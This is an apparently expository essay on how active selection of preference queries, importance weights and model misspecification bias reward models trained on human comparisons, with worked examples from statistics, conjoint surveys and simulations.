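### Networks that fit every training answer

Another reason to doubt the weights is that their effect can weaken during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it faded as the networks learned to classify every training image correctly. By the end, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of an average test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random start.

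The Bradley-Terry loss has the property that causes this. Let $m$ be the preferred answer's lead in score over the rejected one. A comparison with weight $w$ pushes the scores apart with a force of $w\,\sigma(-m)$, and for a large lead

$$w\,\sigma(-m)\approx w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the lead by $\ln 256\approx5.5$. If the model already ranks every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by widening all the leads, so a fixed reduction of 5.5 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a theory of why the effect of weights fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) links the fading to losses with an exponential tail, like this one, and notes that weights need regularisation or early stopping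 to work with such losses.

Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored some of the effect of reweighting, while dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. Removing examples from one class changed the networks' predictions, even though down-weighting that class didn't. When they used extreme weights to fine-tune the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Engineers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, so weights can still matter in a short training run.

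Even with unlimited data, importance weights wouldn't change what a fully flexible model learns. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the best score difference for a query $z$ under weighted DPO:

$$u^*(z)=\log\frac{q(z)}{1-q(z)}+\log\frac{g^+(z)}{g^-(z)}.$$

Here $q(z)$ is the chance that the first answer wins, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the weights the comparison gets if that answer wins or loses. An importance weight depends on how the learner chose the query, not on the annotator's reply, so $g^+=g^-$ and the last term is zero.

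The weights matter when the model has to compromise between queries. The judge in the earlier example overrates longer answers on coding prompts and underrates them on poetry prompts. A reward model that can learn only one length preference must average the two errors. If 80% of the queries are about coding, weights of 0.625 for coding and 2.5 for poetry restore the even mix in which the errors cancel. A model that can learn a separate length preference for each kind of prompt would reproduce both errors, with or without weights. Du and colleagues instead estimate the judge's errors together with the human preferences, choosing comparisons that help to separate the two.

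### Weighted preference training since 2025

Recent work shows that weighting training data can change modern reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that weights each training pair and retrains the reward model to make it rely less on surface cues. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that learned weights were effective on human preference data of mixed quality. In both cases the weights are chosen for their effect on the trained model, so they don't have to match any selection probabilities.

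Importance weights in the strict sense appear in work on a different shift. During RLHF the chatbot changes, so its answers come to differ from those that the annotators compared. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(A\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B\mid x)},$$

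where $\pi(A\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $A$ to prompt $x$. In their main test, a small language model summarised Reddit posts and a larger reward model stood in for human judges. The summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under ordinary RLHF.

Most of that gain may come from another change Ackermann and colleagues made, to the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to an earlier version of itself. In a single-run comparison, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of the time, the new penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also raised the weights to the power of 0.001. If the current chatbot is 10% more likely to produce each of 200 words across two answers, the raw weight is about 190 million, but raising it to that power reduces it to 1.02. Neither of their two ablations retrains the reward model with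 equal weights, so we can't isolate what such mild weights contributed.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, put the same ratio, capped, into DPO. They found that it reduced the decline in quality that can occur as DPO training continues, especially when little else kept the chatbot near its starting point. Neither study used weights to undo active selection, so both provide only indirect evidence about that use.

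### The selection probability of a preference pair

In an image pool, the learner picks one image and the engineer needs one probability. A preference query has several parts, each with its own chance of selection:

$$q(\text{query})=P(x)\;P(A,B\mid x)\;P(\text{annotator}\mid x,A,B).$$

The weight is the product of three factors under the target distribution divided by their product under the sampling distribution. If each factor differs between the two distributions by up to 4 times in either direction, the weight can be anywhere from 1/64 to 64.

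The middle factor combines the chance that a language model wrote those two answers with the chance that the rule then picked that pair. In Asghari and colleagues' system, weights based only on the second chance would correct the mix of pairs among the answers already written, but not the difference between those answers and the ones a later chatbot would write. The annotator factor matters if, for example, the company sends hard comparisons to specialists whose preferences differ from those of ordinary users.

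Engineers must also choose a target distribution of pairs. A chatbot normally gives its users one answer, so real use doesn't supply a natural frequency for each pair. Ackermann and colleagues use the pairs that the current chatbot would generate, so the right weights change whenever the chatbot does.

In top-$k$ selection, the learner takes the $k$ highest-scoring candidates, so every chosen query had a selection probability of 1. Weights based on these probabilities are all equal and do not correct the sampling bias. Farquhar and colleagues note that uncertainty scores are often so noisy that selection is partly random in practice. However, an engineer would have to repeat the scoring many times to estimate the resulting probabilities.

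The alternative is to model the selection afterwards. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) does this for rankings in which popular items appear in more comparisons, using estimates of how often each item was available. Such estimates may correct only part of the bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tests this on a measure of how language models reason, calculated only from problems the models solved correctly. Weights based on the number of reasoning steps closed 23% of the gap between this measure and the known figure for all problems, and a more flexible version closed 34%.

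### Effective sample size and clipping

Even correct weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the rest. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision. For 1,000 comparisons spread as in the earlier table of four kinds, it is 571.

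A more extreme rule does much worse. Suppose ordinary comparisons make up 50.5% of real use but only 10 of the 1,000 queries, while hard comparisons supply the other 990. The ordinary ones then have a weight of 50.5 and the hard ones a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{(10\times50.5+990\times0.5)^2}{10\times50.5^2+990\times0.5^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{25{,}750}\approx39.$$

In training, one mistaken answer to an ordinary comparison would count as much as 101 answers to hard ones. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error of a weighted reward model grows in proportion to the largest weight.

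The formula can overstate how much reweighting increases variance. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows in its derivation that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to how far each value lies from the average. In the earlier pool of ten comparisons they were related, and the weights made the estimate less variable. That benefit may not carry over to training, which follows the gradient of the loss. Farquhar and colleagues show that the ideal selection probabilities for estimating a gradient are proportional to its size on each example, and that they differ from one parameter to the next.

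A common remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit with the limit itself. Nguyen and colleagues do this in DPO, and *SIPO* (2025) does it in preference training for image generators. In the example, a limit of 5 raises the effective sample size from 39 to 597 but cuts the ordinary comparisons' share of the total weight from 50.5% to 9%. If the reward model is right on 95% of ordinary comparisons and 60% of hard ones, its true accuracy is 78%. The clipped estimate averages 63%, not much better than the 60% obtained without weights. More queries chosen in the same way would make the clipped estimate more precise, but its average would stay at about 63%.

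Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to a power, which involves the same trade-off. A power of 1 keeps the full correction, and a power of 0 removes it. In a flexible reward model, the remaining bias may do little harm, for the reasons above. An engineer who needs the full correction can avoid clipping by picking a fixed fraction of the queries at random. This limits the weights from the start but uses some labels on comparisons that the selection rule rates as uninformative.

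## Whether Bayesian inference can ignore how the questions were chosen

Importance weights correct for the selection rule by including its probabilities in the calculation. Many Bayesian statisticians think a learner can leave those probabilities out. David MacKay, who wrote *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* in 1992, held that the way a learner collects its data cannot bias Bayesian inference. Farquhar says that MacKay relied on the likelihood principle, and replies that the likelihood is arguably not a complete summary of the evidence. MacKay's argument is valid, but the usual ways of handling preference data often violate its premises.

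### The likelihood principle

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown quantity. According to Tokdar's *The Likelihood Principle*, this function contains all the evidence that an observation carries about the unknown. Two experiments whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor should lead to the same conclusions.

Suppose one person flips a coin 12 times and gets three heads. Another person keeps flipping until the third head, which happens to arrive on the twelfth flip. If $\theta$ is the chance of heads, the two likelihoods are

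$$220\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 55\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^9.$$

The first is four times the second for every value of $\theta$, so under the principle the two people have the same evidence about the coin. A classical significance test treats them differently. If the coin is fair, the chance of a proportion of heads this low or lower is 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second, so only the second person can reject fairness at the usual 5% level. The test depends on results that could have happened but didn't, and these differ between the two plans.

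Bayesian updating satisfies the likelihood principle automatically. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so any constant factor in the likelihood cancels when the learner rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

### How the selection factor cancels

To apply this to preference queries, the argument needs five premises:

1. The learner picks each query using only the recorded history, meaning the pool, the earlier queries and answers, and random numbers that have nothing to do with people's preferences.
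2. Given the query, the answer depends on the reward function and on chance, but not on why the learner asked.
3. Every answer that influenced the choice of queries enters the likelihood.
4. The selection rule has no unknown settings of its own that carry information about the reward function.
5. The model class contains a correct description of how people choose.

Let $x_t$ be query number $t$, $y_t$ its answer, $h_{t-1}$ the record before that query, and $\theta$ the reward function. The learner picks $x_t$ with probability $q(x_t\mid h_{t-1})$, which doesn't contain $\theta$. The person then gives answer $y_t$ with probability $p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)$. Multiplying these over $n$ rounds gives the joint likelihood of the queries and the answers:

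$$p(x_{1:n},y_{1:n}\mid\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^n q(x_t\mid h_{t-1})\;\prod_{t=1}^n p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta).$$

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior $p(\theta)$ and divides by the same expression totalled over every possible reward function $\theta'$. The product of the $q$ terms is the same for all of them, so it cancels:

$$p(\theta\mid h_n)=\frac{p(\theta)\prod_t p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_t p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

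The learner would reach exactly this posterior if it had happened on the same queries at random and received the same answers.

An active learner chooses queries using its estimate of the reward function, which it computes from the recorded answers. Once $h_{t-1}$ includes those answers, the true reward function has no further influence on what the learner asks, so $q$ does not depend on $\theta$.

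Unlike importance weighting, Bayesian inference doesn't require every candidate to have some chance of selection. If the rule always takes the top-scoring candidate, that candidate's selection probability is 1, and it still cancels from the posterior.

The same reasoning applies to reward models fit by maximum likelihood, without a prior. Taking logarithms turns the $q$ terms into an added constant, which doesn't change which reward function fits best. If all five premises hold, the unweighted Bradley-Terry loss is the right one to minimise, and importance weights would mostly make the fit noisier.

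MacKay acknowledges in the abstract that the proposed criteria for choosing data all assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness". If that assumption fails, the selection factor still cancels, but the choice of questions can determine which wrong reward function the posterior concentrates on, as with the straight line in Sloman and colleagues' example.

### Missing answers and ignorable selection

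An active learner's unasked queries can be seen as missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the missing data. For Bayesian inference, the selection is ignorable when two conditions hold. The data must be "missing at random", which means that the pattern of gaps may depend on the recorded answers but not on the missing ones. The parameters of the process that causes the gaps must also be "distinct" from the ones the analyst wants to estimate. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always gives correct inferences.

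Frequentist inference, which is based on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, requires more than Bayesian inference. Rubin adds the condition that the data be "observed at random", so which answers are missing can't depend on the observed answers either. An active learner violates this condition by design, because it uses earlier answers to choose the next question. A frequentist analysis may therefore need to account for the selection rule even when a Bayesian analysis of the same data can ignore it.

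Astronomy is a useful test case because its selection probabilities can be impossible to write down. Large surveys produce lists of candidates, and astronomers then decide which ones to examine with another telescope, often with incomplete information. *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You* (Essick and Farah, 2026) shows that the analysis doesn't need to model those decisions, as long as it includes all the survey data they were based on and all the follow-up data.

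A simulated search for stars with dark companions produced 1,396 candidates, and the simulated astronomers followed up the 100 that looked most promising. Of those, 74% had a dark companion, compared with 21% of all candidates and 7.4% of the underlying population. The analysis ignored how the astronomers chose those 100, but its 90% interval for the population share, 1.5% to 9.3%, still contained the true 7.4%.

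Essick and Farah still had to model which stars the survey detects, since undetected stars leave no record. A company that wants to know a whole population's preferences has the same problem with people who never use its product.

Ignorable selection can still affect how much the learner finds out. In a simulation about the expansion rate of the universe, changing which 10 of 50 events were followed up narrowed the posterior by a factor of up to 1.5.

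### A biased average and a correct posterior

Consider an annotator who prefers A to B with probability 0.5. The learner asks once, and asks again only if the answer is B. There are three possible records:

| Record | Chance | Observed share of A | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0.67 |
| B, then A | 25% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B, then B | 25% | 0 | 0.25 |

The learner stops when A is ahead and continues when A is behind, so the observed share of A is a biased estimator of the true rate of 0.5. Its average is $0.5\times1+0.25\times0.5+0.25\times0=0.625$.

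The posterior means assume a uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The posterior density is $2\theta$ after A, $6\theta(1-\theta)$ after B then A, and $3(1-\theta)^2$ after B then B, and none of these expressions includes the rule for asking again.

If 1,200 annotators have true rates of answering A spread evenly from 0 to 1, on average 600 of them answer A straight away, 200 answer B and then A, and 400 answer B twice. The true rates average 0.67 in the first group, 0.50 in the second and 0.25 in the third. These averages match the posterior means, which are therefore correct.

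The posterior is correct in this sense when averaged over the annotators that the prior describes. For annotators whose true rate is exactly 0.5, the posterior mean averages 0.52, so it too is a slightly biased estimator.

The observed share is biased because a record with one answer gets as much weight as a record with two. Suppose the learner follows the same rule with many annotators who all have a rate of 0.5, and counts all their answers together, as the likelihood does. It collects an average of 1.5 answers from each annotator, of which 0.75 are A, so the overall share approaches 0.5.

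None of this makes the plain average a valid measure of a reward model's accuracy. To estimate that accuracy, a Bayesian would use the posterior to predict people's choices on the target cases and average over those cases.

Frequentists also object that a correct posterior doesn't guarantee a fixed error rate. Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, proved that under mild conditions the prior stops mattering as adaptively collected data accumulate, and Bayesian intervals come to match the standard frequentist ones. But those intervals can be wrong under Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. When a learner uses it in batches on two equally good options, the intervals contain the true values less often than they should in repeated experiments, even with unlimited data. Their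 coverage is still correct on average over the prior.

The blog post *“Intentions” is the new code word for “error probabilities”* (2015) argues on these grounds that accepting the likelihood principle blocks the direct ways of accounting for "biasing selection effects". *Post-ADC Inference* (2026) takes a frequentist approach, treating the whole process from collecting the data to deciding what to test as one selection event and calculating p-values and confidence intervals conditional on it. An engineer who must guarantee a particular error rate regardless of people's true preferences needs a method like this, but the posterior is enough for an engineer who only wants the best conclusion from a single dataset and trusts the prior and the model.

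### The dispute over conjoint surveys

Market researchers debated this issue in the 2000s. In conjoint analysis, respondents compare hypothetical products, and an analyst infers how much each feature adds to a product's value. A popular adaptive version picks the next pair so that the two products are as close as possible in estimated value. Respondents then rate numerically how strongly they prefer one of them.

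Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argued that choosing pairs that look evenly matched biases the estimates through a "winner's curse". In an auction, the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the pair that looks most evenly matched is often one whose preference gap the software has underestimated. The respondent then tends to report a larger gap than predicted, and the software raises its estimates too far.

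Suppose a bag has two optional features, a handle worth 30 points to the respondent and a pocket worth 20. The software first has the respondent compare a bag with only the handle to a bag with only the pocket. The true difference is 10 points, but the respondent's answer is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low.

If the first answer is 30, the pocket looks like the less valuable feature. The most even comparison left is between a bag with the pocket and a plain one, so the software asks about that next. The second answer averages 20, and the software infers that the handle is worth $20+30=50$. If the first answer is −10, the software asks about the handle instead. The second answer then averages 30, and the software infers that the pocket is worth $30+10=40$.

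Over many respondents, the estimate for the handle averages $(50+30)/2=40$ and the estimate for the pocket averages $(20+40)/2=30$. Both are 10 points too high, an error of 33% for the handle and 50% for the pocket. Hauser and Toubia proved that with two features, both estimates are biased upward, and the bias is proportionally larger for the less valuable feature.

They also simulated 1,000 respondents who each answered 20 questions about ten features. The estimate for the least valuable feature was 18% too high, and the one for the most valuable was 12% too high. This also distorted the estimated prices, so a feature worth $150 to respondents was estimated at $142. When they kept the same questions but redrew the random errors in the answers, the bias disappeared. This is strong evidence that the bias arose because the questions depended on errors in earlier answers.

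Liu, Otter and Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) that once the data are collected, an analyst who follows the likelihood principle can ignore how the questions depended on earlier answers.

Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, point to a flaw in the simulation. Each respondent rated the importance of the features before the comparisons, and the software used those ratings to choose its questions. Hauser and Toubia then violated the likelihood principle by leaving the ratings out of the estimation. Their *Technical Appendix* confirms this omission for the ten-feature simulation.

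The omission can't be the whole explanation, though, because the example with the handle and the pocket uses every answer and its estimates are still too high on average. Liu, Otter and Allenby's argument implies that this bias, though it remains on average over repeated surveys, is no reason to adjust the likelihood for the one set of answers the analyst has.

Danaf and colleagues studied a case closer to preference learning, in which people choose from menus and a recommender system uses those choices to build the next menu. They write out the joint likelihood of menus and choices and find that the selection terms drop out if the first menus don't depend on the user's preferences and the analyst uses every menu in the estimation. The estimates are then consistent, although they may be biased in small samples.

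If the analyst leaves out the starting record $h_0$, the cancellation fails. The chance of seeing the first adaptive menu $x_1$ is now an average over all the starting records that could have led to it:

$$Q(x_1\mid\theta)=\sum_{h_0}q(x_1\mid h_0)\,p(h_0\mid\theta).$$

This contains $\theta$, so it doesn't cancel. In simulations by Danaf and colleagues, when the start depended on preferences, the resulting bias shrank as each user made more choices.

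Hauser and Toubia also found an error in the opposite direction. When they let the simulated respondents differ in what they valued and fitted one regression to all of them, the estimates were 41% too low on average. Redrawing the random errors didn't help this time. The software tended to ask respondents about features they cared little about, so the answers about each feature came disproportionately from people who didn't value it much.

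### What happens if the first answers are gone

The same thing can happen with simple preference queries. Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9 and the other half prefer it with probability 0.1, so the overall rate is 0.5. The learner asks everyone once, then asks again only those who said B. Someone then deletes the first answers, perhaps because they came from a pilot round or a retention period ran out.

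Of all users, 5% usually prefer A but happened to say B, and 45% usually prefer B and said so. The group that the learner asks again is therefore one tenth A-lovers and nine tenths B-lovers. Their second answers are A with probability

$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18.$$

An analyst who treats these as ordinary answers will conclude that the rate is 0.18 instead of 0.5, and that only 10% of users are A-lovers. A larger sample would only make the analyst more certain of both conclusions.

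The selection factor has come back. If $\lambda$ is the share of A-lovers, the learner asks a user again with probability $0.1\lambda+0.9(1-\lambda)=0.9-0.8\lambda$. Among the users it asks again, the chance of answering A is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.9-0.8\lambda},$$

which equals 0.18 when $\lambda=0.5$. An analyst who knows the rule and these two rates can therefore still recover the right share from the second answers alone. With the first answers restored, the analyst doesn't need to know the rule, because half of those answers were A. The analyst does need a model in which users differ. A model that gives everyone the same rate would arrive at 0.39 even with every answer included, because the model is wrong.

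Deleting the first answers causes bias because a user's first answer helps predict that user's second. If every user had a rate of 0.5, the second answers would be evenly split with or without the deletion, and the analyst would lose only data. Preference datasets nearly always come from people who differ, so it isn't safe to assume that all users have the same rate.

The likelihood principle does not allow an analyst to delete answers, a point *A Chess Scandal Revisited* makes about a dispute over cherry-picked chess results. The principle makes hypothetical data irrelevant, but it requires the analyst to use all the observed data.

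### Skipped questions, dropped ties and hidden reasons

Philosophers have a broader rule, the requirement of total evidence. Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, notes that the evidence often includes background information about how someone collected it. In a standard illustration from Arthur Eddington, a fisherman catches no small fish because his net has wide holes, so he shouldn't conclude that the sea contains none. When selection is ignorable, knowing how the learner chose its queries adds no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the record. Several common practices in preference collection make selection non-ignorable.

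Annotators may skip questions for reasons connected to their answers. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B on a query, but those who would choose A are embarrassed to say so and skip it half the time. The record then shows 25% A, 50% B and 25% skipped, so A gets only a third of the recorded answers. The data aren't missing at random, because the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself. Based on the record alone, A's true share could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on what the skippers would have said.

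Many interfaces let annotators call a comparison a tie, and engineers may drop ties because the basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for them. Suppose 90% of annotators choose A on one query and 10% choose B. On another query, 9% choose A, 1% choose B and 90% call it a tie. Once the ties are dropped, the votes favour A nine to one on both queries, and the fitted reward for A is about 2.2 higher than for B in each case. The reward model therefore learns a strong preference on the second query, where most annotators were indifferent. Active selection makes this worse if the selection rule favours near-ties, because annotators call ties most often on those queries.

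Filters that depend on the answers cause a similar problem. Suppose a team collects answers in batches of three and keeps only batches with at least two A's because it believes the others are unreliable. If the true rate is 0.5, the kept batches will average 75% A's. To correct for this, the analyst would have to divide the likelihood of each kept batch by the probability that a batch is kept, which depends on the unknown rate.

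*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a result by Mandel and Rinott on this kind of filter, which keeps an experiment only if it had two or more successes. The filter changes the Bayesian answer if all the experiments share one success rate, but not if each has its own rate, drawn independently from the prior, because the discarded experiments then carry no information about the rate in the one the analyst kept. An analyst who searches complete records of many unrelated annotators for the most unusual one can therefore use that annotator's posterior without adjustment, provided the prior correctly describes how annotators vary.

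Selection can also depend on information that the reward model never receives. Suppose a support team forwards only conversations in which the user complained, and annotators prefer the longer answer in 60% of all conversations but in 30% of those with complaints. If the training data don't record the complaints, the reward model will learn the 30% figure and apply it everywhere. Recording complaints as a feature lets the model learn a separate rate for each kind of conversation, but only if the data also include some conversations without complaints.

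Rubin's condition that the parameters be distinct can fail if an engineer already knows from private tests what users like and uses that knowledge to choose pairs. The choice of pairs is then also evidence about the reward function. Ignoring that evidence loses information, but it doesn't distort what the answers show as long as they depend only on the pair and the reward function.

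## How a wrong model of choice turns chosen questions into lasting error

A Bayesian learner can ignore the rule used to select questions only if its model class contains a correct description of how people choose. Almost no reward model meets that condition exactly. When the condition fails, the choice of questions affects which wrong reward function the learner converges to, and collecting more answers in the same way doesn't correct the error.

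### The best fit depends on the questions

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a predicted probability is from the true one. If people prefer the first answer with probability $p$ and the model predicts $\hat p$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=p\log\frac{p}{\hat p}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p},$$

which is zero only when the two agree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the expected Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function $r$ is, up to a constant factor on the last term,

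$$L(r)=C+D_q(r),\qquad D_q(r)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_r(z)\big)\big].$$

Here $q$ is the query distribution, $p(z)$ is the true choice probability for comparison $z$, $p_r(z)$ is the predicted one, and $C$ is the same for every reward function. Training therefore minimises the average divergence over the queries, not over the target cases.

If one reward function predicts every choice probability correctly, its divergence from the true probabilities is zero on every comparison, so it has the lowest average divergence whatever the learner asks. A misspecified model has errors on some comparisons whichever reward function is chosen, and fitting it makes those errors smallest where the queries are most frequent.

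A Bayesian learner ends up in the same place, provided the mix of queries settles down. After $n$ answers, the log of the posterior odds between two reward functions is roughly

$$\log\frac{p(r_1\mid\text{data})}{p(r_2\mid\text{data})}\approx n\,\big[D_q(r_2)-D_q(r_1)\big].$$

The query distribution determines the sign of the bracket, and $n$ only multiplies the bracket. If $r_1$ fits the queries better but $r_2$ fits the target cases better, every further batch of similar queries makes the learner more certain of $r_1$.

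### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose options differ in one feature, $x$, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in real use, and people value an option at $x^2$. In each query, the learner shows an option next to one with $x=0$ and asks how much better the first option is. The answers average $x^2$, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.5$. The learner wrongly assumes that value is linear, $\beta x$, and estimates the slope $\beta$.

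For graded answers with normal noise, the lowest average divergence is the lowest average squared error over the queries. The slope therefore settles at

$$\beta_q=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[x^3]}{\mathbb{E}_q[x^2]}.$$

With random queries this is $(1/4)/(1/3)=0.75$. The mean squared error on the target cases is $0.0125+(\beta-0.75)^2/3$, so no other slope does better.

Now let the learner maximise expected information gain. A query at $x$ has a gain of $\tfrac12\log(1+x^2v/\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the learner's current variance for the slope. This is highest at $x=1$ whatever people have answered so far, so the learner asks the same question every time.

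| | Random queries | Information-maximising queries |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in the long run | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mean squared error on target cases | 0.0125 | 0.033 |
| Posterior variance after $n$ answers | $3\sigma^2/n$ | $\sigma^2/n$ |
| Typical 95% interval after 100 answers | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Typical 95% interval after 10,000 answers | 0.733 to 0.767 | 0.990 to 1.010 |

With the chosen queries, the learner has a third of the posterior variance but more than twice the error. After 100 answers, it typically puts the odds at about 270,000 to 1 in favor of a slope of 1 over the better slope of 0.75.

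The learner's data don't show the mistake, because a line with slope 1 predicts the average answer at $x=1$ perfectly and the learner has no answers from anywhere else. The information gain doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the learner calculates the gain on the assumption that some straight line is correct.

A few random queries hardly help by themselves. If the learner picks 10% of its queries at random and asks the rest at $x=1$, the slope converges to 0.99. Importance weights would bring it back to 0.75, but only by discarding the 90% of answers collected at $x=1$, because that single point has essentially no weight in the target distribution.

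### Simulations with polynomials

Sloman and colleagues tested how much of this happens in Bayesian adaptive design, where the learner maximises expected information gain. They measured misspecification as the average KL divergence, over the target distribution, between the true model and the best-fitting member of the learner's model class. It is zero if the class contains the truth. They measured active learning bias as

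$$\frac{\text{expected loss of the adaptively trained model}}{\text{expected loss of the best-fitting model}}-1,$$

where the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcomes.

The main simulations used a quadratic curve with random coefficients as the truth, with $x$ from 0 to 100 and noise with a standard deviation of 100. Each of the 1,000 simulated experiments had 100 queries, and the fitted models were a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic. With the quadratic and the cubic, which can both describe the truth, adaptive queries reduced the loss faster than random ones, but both methods ended at the same level. With the straight line, adaptive queries ended with a higher loss than random ones.

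Sloman and colleagues found more bias when misspecification was more severe, both here and when they fitted a quadratic to a cubic curve. The learner asked the same questions in mild and severe cases, but the unrepresentative sample did more damage in the severe ones. The questions were the same because, in linear regression with known noise, the best queries don't depend on the answers. So a worse model choosing worse questions, which the researchers had expected, can't explain the result.

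They then had the learner assume a noise level of 1,000 instead of the true 100, and the bias disappeared. The higher noise level changes the predictions but also slightly changes the queries, so they repeated the test with the queries the learner had chosen under the correct noise level. The bias fell by nearly as much. They concluded that almost all the protection comes from the wider spread of the predictions.

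However, wider predictions mostly reduce the loss without correcting the fitted curve. In the $x^2$ example, a learner that assumes more noise still queries only $x=1$ and still fits a slope of 1. Its expected log loss exceeds that of the 0.75 line by $0.0208/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 1.04 if it assumes $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.01 if $\sigma=1$.

Sloman and colleagues' figures are consistent with this reading. The largest misspecification in their simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85 when the assumed noise rose. For normal distributions, overstating the standard deviation tenfold adds 1.81 by itself, so the wrong shape of the curve accounts for only about 0.04 of the 1.85. That is a hundredth of its earlier contribution, because the divergence divides squared errors by the assumed variance. Assuming more noise therefore protects well against overconfident predictions, but it does little to help an engineer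 who uses the scores to pick the best answer.

### Gambles and a theory that leaves out loss aversion

Sloman and colleagues also simulated a preference experiment. The pool had 200 random gambles, each with a probability $p$ of winning an amount $G$ and otherwise a loss of $L$ dollars. In each query, a simulated person chose between a gamble and nothing. The learner assumed a simple form of expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

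$$V=pG^{\alpha}-(1-p)L^{\alpha},$$

and the chance of accepting it is $\sigma(V)$, the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The learner had only $\alpha$ to estimate, a number between 0 and 1.

When the simulated people followed this formula, adaptive queries found the right $\alpha$ faster than random ones, and the two methods ended with the same loss. In the other condition, the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which better describes real choices under risk. It replaces the probabilities with distorted weights $w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$ and multiplies losses by a loss-aversion factor $\Lambda$, here between 1 and 2. In this condition, adaptive queries led to a systematically higher loss than random queries. As with the polynomials, more misspecification generally meant more bias, but the relationship was weaker.

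The learner's formula leaves out loss aversion, which matters for a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing \$10. Expected utility theory in this form gives this gamble a value of zero for every $\alpha$, so it predicts that people accept half the time. With $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$ and $\Lambda=1.5$, prospect theory predicts that they accept 33% of the time. The gamble would be good evidence of loss aversion, but all values of $\alpha$ give the same prediction, so its expected information gain is zero and a rule that maximises information about $\alpha$ would rank it last.

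The bias also shrank here when the learner assumed that choices were noisier than they really were, with a sensitivity to value of 0.1 instead of the true 1. In a related test with yes-or-no answers, it shrank but didn't disappear. This protection isn't reliable for reward models, because if engineers assume that choices are ten times less sensitive to scores, training can make every score difference ten times larger and leave the predictions unchanged. Only a prior or a penalty on large scores would prevent that.

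### Which errors matter for reward models

A reward model built on a large language model can easily learn a curve like $x^2$, so it is less prone to this kind of error than a one-parameter formula. But making the network larger doesn't remove the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that an answer has the same score whatever it is compared with.

Context effects violate the assumption that an answer has the same score in every comparison. An annotator might notice that an answer lacks a safety warning only when the other answer includes one. The annotator would then rate the answer lower in those comparisons, so its fitted score would depend on how often the learner pairs it with an answer that has the warning.

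Noise that varies between comparisons is another problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as $\eta_z+\beta_z\Delta_z$. Here $\Delta_z$ is the difference in value the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta_z$ is the attention the comparison gets, and $\eta_z$ covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. A 50-50 split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few people notice.

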